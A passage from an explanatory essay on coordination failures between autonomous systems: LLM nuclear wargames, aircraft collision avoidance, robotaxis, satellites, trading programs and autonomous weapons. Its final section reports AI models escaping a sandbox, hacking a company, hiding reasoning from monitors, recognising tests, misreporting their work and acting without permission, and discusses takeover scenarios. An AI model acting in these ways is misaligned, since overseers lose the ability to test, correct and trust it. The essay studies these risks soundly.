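First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, even though they could not read each other's messages until the next period. The prospect of talking must therefore have made some agents more willing to wait. The effect ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5 to 45 for GPT-5 Mini. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed a useful rule that anyone who meant to attack should announce it a round earlier. Of the wars that still broke out with messages, four in five were one-sided, compared with about half without messages.

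These agents met copies of themselves, so the experiment is little evidence of how different models would treat each other. But Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random accident made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model was told.

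In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent moved to a less severe action only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In open-ended scenarios it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In scenarios with a deadline it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced, and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the final turn. Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. The long history between them was worse for Gemini than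 no history, because it made Gemini confident in the wrong prediction.

Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Payne also notes that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but reached that level twice because the accident rule made its choices more severe. Gemini deliberately chose it once.

### What the simulations measure

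Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating wargames played by AI models as evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Wargames are a way of studying human judgement under pressure, so a game without people provides information only about the models. They also find it unsurprising that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve in far more depth than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the texts that models are trained on.

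League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the aims written into a game cause escalation, rather than the models' dispositions. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players that set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, although they held some nuclear demonstrations. They found ways out again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

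They had only a few runs of each version, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no set goals, and they could write any move instead of picking one from a list. They say they don't know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Payne's scoring gives their suspicion some support, because the side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that never conceded may have been following the rules it was given. But under the same rules, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without any nuclear use, so the choice of model also mattered.

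A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put thousands of variations of 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended threats more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model. These were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no later turns, which accounts for some of the gap with Payne's results. If two sides each had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, the chance of nuclear use over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would be 48 percent. The other half of the gap must come from something else, such as the goals, the scenarios or the models.

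Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model may still help to draw up the options those people see. Inconsistent advice from a model makes a crisis harder to predict for both sides.

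### What governments can settle beforehand

After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow tried to reduce how much they would have to improvise. They agreed on a direct teletype line in 1963. In 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which gave their crews common signals and banned mock attacks on each other's ships. These rules covered the kind of encounter B-59's crew had faced, and the two governments worked them out in advance, without time pressure.

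A hotline can be more useful for explaining accidents than for making threats. By Fearon's argument, a leader who calls to say "we will fight over this" tells the other side very little. A call about a stray missile or a false alarm can help more, since both sides want to avoid a war that neither chose. But a government that had attacked on purpose might also call it an accident, so the explanation is more convincing with evidence the other side can check, such as bombers returning to base. A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

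India and Pakistan have also made some preparations, though none of them helps a radar crew interpret a wave of drones. A 1988 agreement bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. They warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, and their heads of military operations have a telephone line, which they used to settle the ceasefire in 2025.

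The parties to a nuclear crisis have usually dealt with each other before, and they can prepare much of what they need in advance. They can set up a communication channel, agree on signals for their crews and a list of forbidden targets, and build forces that can survive a first strike, so that leaders are not forced to act quickly. Crises differ in how much each government is willing to risk, which weapons it has acquired since the last crisis, and what it believes the last crisis proved. Agreed signals could help with new weapons, because both sides gain if a crew can tell a patrol from an attack. How much each side would risk is harder to settle in advance, because each government has a reason to hide it.

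## First meetings between autonomous systems

When two airliners are on a collision course, their crews have nothing to hide from each other. Both want to avoid a crash, and neither cares which plane passes above the other, so their meeting is almost a pure coordination problem. Regulators and manufacturers have also prepared for it far better than anyone has prepared for meetings between robotaxis, satellites, trading programs or weapons.

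### How two aircraft decide which one climbs

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which works independently of ground controllers. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track them. It calculates the time until the closest approach to another aircraft by dividing the distance between the two by their closing speed. At cruising height, a recorded voice warns the pilots of traffic when about 48 seconds remain, and orders a climb or a descent when about 35 remain.

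By then the two aircraft need opposite manoeuvres, because if both climb or both descend they may still collide. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers worked on designs that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, largely because compatible manoeuvres require a reliable link between the two. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes in a 2011 booklet how two TCAS units use such a link:

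1. Each unit checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice.
2. If it hasn't, the unit chooses up or down from the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and sends its choice to the other.
3. If it has, the unit chooses the opposite direction.
4. If both units chose at the same moment and picked the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

The units repeat these messages every second, and each message restricts what the other unit can do. When one unit has chosen to climb, its message limits the other to descending. The receiving unit doesn't have to guess what the message means, as a player must with the light in Cat and Dog, which could mean either animal.

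Usually one unit detects the threat slightly before the other, which breaks the symmetry. The address rule covers cases where both detect it at once. Giving way to the lower address is as arbitrary as letting eastbound traffic through the tunnel first, but aircraft makers have agreed on it, so two aircraft already share the rule when they first meet.

Since software version 7.0, two aircraft can swap roles if the situation changes after the first order. Only the aircraft with the lower address may start the swap, and only once per encounter. The other aircraft follows, even if its software is older.

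Engineers tested that swap on a scale few other fields can match. Chludzinski (1999) describes how Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, simulated about two million meetings between TCAS aircraft, based on real tracks from American airspace, and examined every near-collision that the new version failed to prevent. According to the FAA, safety studies predict that TCAS cuts near-collisions to less than a tenth of what they would otherwise be, though the studies also found that it causes a few. TCAS depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots who respond within about five seconds, and it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

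A fatal collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for a collision avoidance system. Congress made one compulsory only after another fatal collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986. It gave airlines until the end of 1993, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision, to install the system on their larger aircraft.

### Überlingen: two workable rules at once

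On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and both had working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS).

A single controller in Zurich was responsible for them. The other controller on duty had gone to rest, a habit the company had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed its visual warning of conflicts, and had switched off the main telephone lines. The controller was also guiding a late Airbus from a second workstation. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and telephoned Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

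BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a descent | Flying level |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | Descending |
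| 22 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | Descending | The crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot had pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

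The two TCAS units chose compatible manoeuvres at the first attempt, and the investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed them. They also found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

Each crew's actions had some basis in its guidance. The Tupolev's operating manual described the crew's own lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets the international rules, left pilots free to use their own judgement. The Boeing's operator, however, based its training on an American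 circular that put TCAS first. This was a cross-play failure in which the incompatible conventions were in the training manuals rather than the software.

The investigators also noticed that the Tupolev's crew had missed an inference. When one crew receives an order to climb, the other has very probably just received an order to descend. The controller did not know about the Boeing's order to descend either, because TCAS did not report its orders to the ground automatically and the Boeing's radio call coincided with one from the Airbus.

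The version of TCAS on board could swap the two aircraft's roles when one crew was not complying, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost level with each other.

This lesson could have been learned in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, puts the gap between them at 35 feet. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account on a flight company's website, Japan published its report eleven days after the German collision and asked ICAO to give TCAS priority. The German investigators made the same request in October 2002, and ICAO changed the rule in November 2003. The standard for software that handles two aircraft descending together followed in June 2008.

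A near miss had exposed the fault 17 months before it killed anyone, but no worldwide rule addressed it in time. Überlingen also shows that an agreement between machines may be unusable if the people carrying it out have a conflicting agreement with someone else. TCAS made flying much safer, but it created a new coordination problem between the machine and the controller. ICAO added a successor, ACAS X, to its standards in November 2022 through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. Evaluators had first tested it in the safety simulation they used for the latest version of TCAS.

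### Robotaxis on a dead-end street

Traffic law is a much older prior agreement, but it does not settle who should back up when several cars get stuck. On 6 December 2025, somebody posted a video of three Waymo robotaxis stuck on a hilly residential street in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed that two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street (Zhou, 2025, *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). They blocked a third, and Waymo's roadside team drove the two cars back to the depot.

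Most of the rest is inference, because the video shows only the aftermath. Viewers can't tell whether the first two cars had each waited for the other, whether both had moved at once, or whether one had misjudged the turn. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that human drivers settle such moments with eye contact and body language, while driverless cars follow rigid rules and each act independently. That is plausible, but Waymo's statement neither confirms nor rules it out. Carscoops, a motoring site, joked that the cars' sensors were stuck in an endless debate about who should go first.

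All three cars belonged to one company and presumably ran much the same software, so any coordination failure here was not between unfamiliar systems. The difficulty may have been symmetry breaking, as with the two identical vehicles at the tunnel. Waymo could solve that by itself, either by copying the aircraft rule and having the car with the higher fleet number back up, or by having a central program assign the roles.

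Two weeks later a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

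Stopping to ask a person for help is a safe fallback for one self-driving car, but when many cars did this at once, there were too few people to help them, and the stopped cars became obstacles. A fallback that many systems share needs testing with all of them using it at once.

These standoffs still leave plenty of room to adapt. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video in which two Waymo cars sit facing each other until one turns right. Not every jam involves a conflict over which car goes first. When six Waymo cars blocked the way to a San Francisco motorway in April 2024, drivers got past by moving some traffic cones.

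Little is publicly known about meetings between different companies' robotaxis, which are the true zero-shot case. Waymo reported more than 1,400 crashes to the federal regulator between July 2021 and November 2025, but according to Zhou the data don't show whether the other vehicle was driving itself. Robotaxis may handle these meetings well, since they already have to cope with human drivers, who vary far more than robotaxis do. But human drivers also do much of the adapting. In Hayler and colleagues' tunnel game, where no human was there to give way, programs from different language models failed 17 percent of the time. One extra field on the regulator's crash form would at least show whether meetings between robotaxis are causing collisions.

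### Two satellites that can both move

When two working satellites may collide, their operators usually have days to react, so the main difficulty is knowing each other's plans. One satellite should move and the other should stay on course, because if both move, their manoeuvres may cancel out. Debris doesn't pose this problem, since only the satellite can move. Encounters between working satellites will become more frequent as companies launch fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites (ESA, *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44*, 2019).

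In late August 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) calculated a growing risk that its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus would hit Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. *SOS SOS SOS*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the sequence of events. On Wednesday 28 August, ESA contacted the Starlink team, which did not plan to act. By Thursday evening the estimated risk had passed 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA moves a satellite. On Sunday ESA decided to move Aeolus, and on Monday 2 September the satellite fired its thrusters three times, half an orbit before the possible collision.

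SpaceX said it had never received the alert it expected (Gizmodo, 2019). ESA was therefore acting on an answer SpaceX had given when the risk was lower. That answer still held, since Starlink 44 stayed on course, but SpaceX might well have changed it after seeing the new figure. ESA's announcement of the manoeuvre then set off a public controversy, recounted in The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. No traffic rule specified which satellite should move.

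Some pairs of operators have since settled which of them moves. In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft and that NASA's would stay put. Their agreement serves the same purpose as the address rule for aircraft. The next month, SpaceX and a rival, OneWeb, gave conflicting accounts of a close approach. OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off Starlink's automatic avoidance system, a crude way to break the symmetry, so that OneWeb could safely steer its own satellite away. SpaceX denied that it had been a near miss.

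Separate agreements work for a few large operators but scale badly, while a common rule would cover all operators. Ten operators need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and an eleventh needs ten more before its first launch.

The stakes are higher in a satellite collision than in one on the road, because the fragments can threaten other satellites for years. Small risks also add up, so operators who ignored every warning with a 1 in 10,000 risk would have a 50% chance of at least one collision after about 6,900 warnings.

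### Trading programs and the five-second pause

In financial markets, thousands of programs trade with partners they can't identify, and warning times are seconds rather than days. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, losing roughly 600 points in five minutes. It regained most of those points within half an hour.

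In a joint report that September, the American securities and futures regulators traced the worst of the fall to one large sale. An investor's program was selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

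As a simplified example, suppose that each contract the first program sells leads to twelve trades within a minute. Nine percent of twelve is 1.08, so the program then sells slightly more than one contract for each one it sold before, and its selling speeds up although nothing has happened in the outside world. With eleven trades, the figure is 0.99 and the selling slows down. The fault lies in how the programs interact, so an owner can't find it by testing one program alone.

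An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and prices began to recover. Other exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. People still dispute the causes. Prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

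The flash crash was only partly a coordination problem. The selling program didn't need to match anyone else's choice. The buyers faced something closer to a stag hunt, because staying in the market was safer if others stayed too. The pause let them return together, under a rule that every trader had accepted in advance by using the exchange. Cancelling trades then undid some of the remaining damage. Both remedies would be harder to apply to weapons, because there is no exchange to stop them and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

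### Could opposing weapons start a war by themselves?

In its *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as, in essence, a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The worry is what happens when two such systems from hostile countries meet.

CNAS (2021), a Washington research group, reports that scholars in China and the United States expect autonomous systems to speed up combat beyond human control. Some Chinese writers call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side may have to hand control to its own machines to keep up. Leaders could then struggle to limit or end the fighting. Others call the result a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic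 Stability* discusses among the risks people attribute to military AI.

Such a war could begin in two ways. A weapon might malfunction and fire. Or it might do what its owner intended, but the other side's system might classify the action as more hostile than it was. For example, a patrol drone might routinely jam the radio of any aircraft that comes close, while the aircraft's software treats jamming as the start of an attack.

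Testing each system alone may not reveal this danger. Suppose A's system answers every strike with one 10 percent weaker, while B's answers with one 30 percent stronger. When A tests its system against a copy, the exchange dies out. When A's system meets B's, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. If the systems take turns, with one response every two seconds, the strikes are about ten times as strong after a minute. These numbers are invented, and real forces would run out of ammunition, but a minute may be too short for an officer to work out what is happening.

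The best-known attempt to explore this is a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), people played out a crisis in which both sides used AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals meant to calm the crisis. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, points out in a discussion of the game that deterrence used to be between people, but that in future people and machines may have to deter each other, and machines may have to deter other machines.

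This argument warrants caution because a wargame can identify a danger but can't measure how likely it is, since people decide how the imaginary weapons would behave. The language models that escalated in simulated crises are no better as a guide, since nobody designed them to control weapons. Even RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary on a possible confrontation between the United States and Russia, argues that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate.

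Weapons also act more slowly than trading programs. A program can resell a contract in a fraction of a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and a ship that has fired its missiles has to reload. These delays give people time to intervene unless the forces are already within range of each other. And a commander who stands to lose only a machine risks less by waiting before shooting back.

Governments also want to keep control of their own forces, so they have good reason to limit what a weapon may do without approval. But a government that expects its rival to remove such limits may remove its own first, for fear of being too slow, which makes this another stag hunt.

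Evidence about first meetings between autonomous systems still comes mostly from arguments and games. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. The first large clash between two autonomous forces is therefore probably still to come.

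### What the UN agreed in November 2026

International rules could supply some of the missing agreement. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block them. According to a UN meeting transcript (2026), the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes a set of elements for a possible agreement.

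A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with them. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. A clear majority had earlier backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three they were gone.

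The final decision, on 21 November, was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, regards the outcome as a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Both views are reasonable, because governments now have a mandate to draft rules but have not decided whether those rules will bind anyone, and Russia or the United States can still veto the result.

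Much of the public debate is about whether a machine may kill without human control. A binding treaty that required a person's approval would help by slowing an encounter down. But it might not solve the problem of first meetings, because the two sides would still need to know what a warning shot or a sudden turn by the other's drone means.

### Where there is still no usable agreement

The table applies the four conditions for a decisive first encounter to each kind of meeting.

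| | No history with the partner | No room to adapt | No usable lesson or prior agreement | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airliners with TCAS** | Yes | Nearly | No, at least since 2003 | Yes |
| **Robotaxis, one company** | No | No, at low speed | Partly | Rarely, at low speed |
| **Robotaxis, different companies** | Partly | No, at low speed | Partly | Rarely, at low speed |
| **Satellites** | Depends on the operators | No | Partly | Yes |
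| **Trading programs** | Mostly | Yes, until trading pauses | No | Mostly not |
| **Opposing weapons** | Yes for the machines, no for their governments | Nearly, at close range | Mostly | Possibly |

Robotaxis from different companies still have no public rule for tight spots that traffic law doesn't cover, but a failure there will usually cause only a few minutes' delay and minor damage. In orbit, any two operators without an agreement still have to improvise. They have days to do it, so a missed message is a bigger danger than a lack of time, and a common rule would help both sides.

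Encounters between opposing weapons are the serious case, and copying TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, would not be enough. TCAS works because each unit can rely on the other's messages. Between enemies, an attacker would want to send any message that made the other side hold its fire. Each government also has a reason to hide its weapons' decision rules, because a rival could exploit them.

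A narrower agreement is more realistic, and people have proposed adapting the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea to autonomous systems. Even without one, a first clash between two machines could be survivable. If both governments treated it as an accident and compared records, they could learn from it as the aviation industry learned from collisions. The clash would be decisive only if it grew into a war before anyone could stop it, or if leaders mistook it for a deliberate attack.

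## Deployments that cannot be repeated

If drones from two countries clash, both governments can at least study the records afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that nobody may be left to do this if the first AI system able to defeat humanity turns against it. People would have to succeed on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It has three premises:

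1. People can run tests only where a failure is survivable.
2. The first deployment able to cause a catastrophe will differ from those tests in ways that matter.
3. If that deployment goes wrong, nobody will be able to correct it.

### What safe tests can teach

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody should run a test that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares relying on a safer test to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may repay the ten dollars only because such a small sum isn't worth stealing.

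Critics mostly accept this but think safe tests can still teach enough. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in less dangerous settings that were similar enough. Developers can also learn from smaller failures, for example by catching a system that tries and fails to seize power. The AI researcher Sam Marks has suggested that systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well.

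In 2026, unreleased AI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the incident as one of two signs of growing risk and announced stronger safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from an environment meant to isolate it. Developers do respond to warnings like these, but it is harder to tell whether they have fixed the underlying cause.

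Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn something from tests, but the question is whether they can learn enough. Experience can also mislead. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, using what it had learned in the First World War. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay them for at least three days. But the German attack was also a single attempt, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted, and it worked, so having only one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely.

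The disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones. Plaut and colleagues could assume a limit on how quickly a mentor's advice loses its value as situations change, but nobody has measured such a limit for AI models, and nobody can infer one from stories about forts and Moon landings.

### Small steps and recognised tests

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapours leaked through a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum, but they couldn't reproduce those eleven months on Earth.

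The main objection is that AI capability grows gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its developer has recently tested something very similar, and there may be many attempts before any system could overpower humanity.

Gradual growth helps only if people learn and make repairs faster than the systems change. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but too quickly for France to build new forts in between. After the near miss over Japan in 2001, aviation's international regulator took nearly three years to change one rule. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, predicts that AI with human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence. Three years with nearly human-level systems, a scenario raised by a commenter, might change that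 conclusion if those systems did much of the safety research and people could check it.

A small step can also bring new behaviour. OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes testing differ from real use even if capability grows slowly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report from November 2026, describes more signs that the model recognised when researchers were evaluating it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports researchers' accounts of advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it.

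Suppose, for example, that an unsafe model misbehaves in half of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of the tests it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 95% | 78% |

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave no differently, so recognition alone isn't evidence of bad intentions. But it makes passing the test much less reassuring.

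### Repairs that can fail

Developers are working hardest to make the third premise false. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making it a top priority to catch and fix misalignment, even after a model has been deployed.

Yudkowsky replies that the means of repair can fail too. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In 1982, after six years on Mars, it received one meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction. An AI system might likewise disable its controls by accident, and a system that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to do it on purpose.

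The strength of this premise depends on the kind of failure. One commenter on the post distinguished AI systems that scheme to gain power from systems that cheat on tasks or misunderstand them. Developers can usually stop and retrain a system that cheats or misunderstands, provided it hasn't already done something irreversible, but a capable scheming system might prevent them from stopping or retraining it.

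Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Developers may not recognise that moment when it comes. Getting through it wouldn't end the danger, since every later system of that strength could also disempower humanity.

### One system or several

Whether one AI system behaves safely is not a coordination problem. Its developer has to build it well, but doesn't have to guess what anybody else will choose. Whether several systems or developers act compatibly is a coordination problem, and it can go badly even when each system would be safe alone. Carlsmith's essay helps to separate the two by distinguishing four situations in which AI could take over:

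- One system could do it alone.
- A group of systems could do it by coordinating.
- Many systems could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short time.
- Many systems could do it without coordinating over a longer time.

Whether a lone system takes over depends only on whether that system is safe. A group of systems that had to coordinate a takeover would face the same difficulties as strangers at the tunnel, and people would be better off if it failed. Systems that share a fault don't need to coordinate, because each would do its part anyway. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever able to take over. That would remove the simplest version of the first critical try, but people would then have to worry about how several systems behave together.

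### New models that have never met

A less dramatic problem arises when a developer releases many copies of a model among other developers' agents. Suppose five companies each test their new model with the other four companies' current models. If all five release on the same day, ten pairs of new models will interact without having been tested together. If they release a week apart, each can test its model with the newest version of the others, so agreeing to stagger releases would remove much of the problem.

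Releases already come quickly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within one month.

A single misunderstanding between two agents rarely does much harm. If one company's delivery agents treat silence as consent to a booking and another company's warehouse agents treat it as refusal, one misunderstanding leaves a lorry outside a locked gate. But if both companies deploy their new agents everywhere on the same morning, thousands of lorries may arrive at locked gates before anyone understands why. Like the two carmakers at the tunnel, neither company could have found the fault by testing its agents with copies of themselves.

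The new agents have no history with each other, may finish a booking in seconds, and have no agreed rule about silence, which meets three of the four conditions for a decisive first encounter. But the lorries can come back the next day, so this is normally a few-shot problem with an expensive first attempt. The first encounter would be decisive if the agents controlled something people couldn't restore, such as the only copy of a hospital's records, and many agents failed before anyone could intervene.

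### Holding back while a rival may not

Developers also have to decide whether to release a model. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready. If both hold it back, each earns 3 from older products. If only one releases, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. If both release, competition leaves them with 2 each. Any release, by one or both, carries the same risk of a disaster that costs each developer 20. The table shows one developer's average result.

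| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **5% risk: hold back** | 3 | −1 |
| **5% risk: release** | 4 | 1 |
| **20% risk: hold back** | 3 | −4 |
| **20% risk: release** | 1 | −2 |

At a 5 percent risk, each developer does better by releasing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent it is a stag hunt, because each developer wants to hold back if the other does. With these payoffs, at a risk of *q*, a developer should hold back when the chance that its rival will hold back is above 0.1/*q*. This threshold is 50 percent at a 20 percent risk and 25 percent at a 40 percent risk.

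Suppose the developers disagree, and one puts the risk at 5 percent while the other puts it at 20. The first will release whatever the other does. The second expects this and releases too, although it thinks this will lead to the worst joint result in the table. They may have to agree on how dangerous the models are before they can both hold back. Even then, the payoffs include only the developers' own losses. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so developers may release a model when almost everyone else would want them to wait.

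In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

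This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back alone when its own tests reveal a fault. It is also a reason not to assume that the next model will behave like the last. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month. It then turned to models it expected to be even more capable, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. We can't infer from this decision what OpenAI would do if its tests looked clean but its staff were still worried, or if a rival were about to release an equally capable model that OpenAI would need a year to match.

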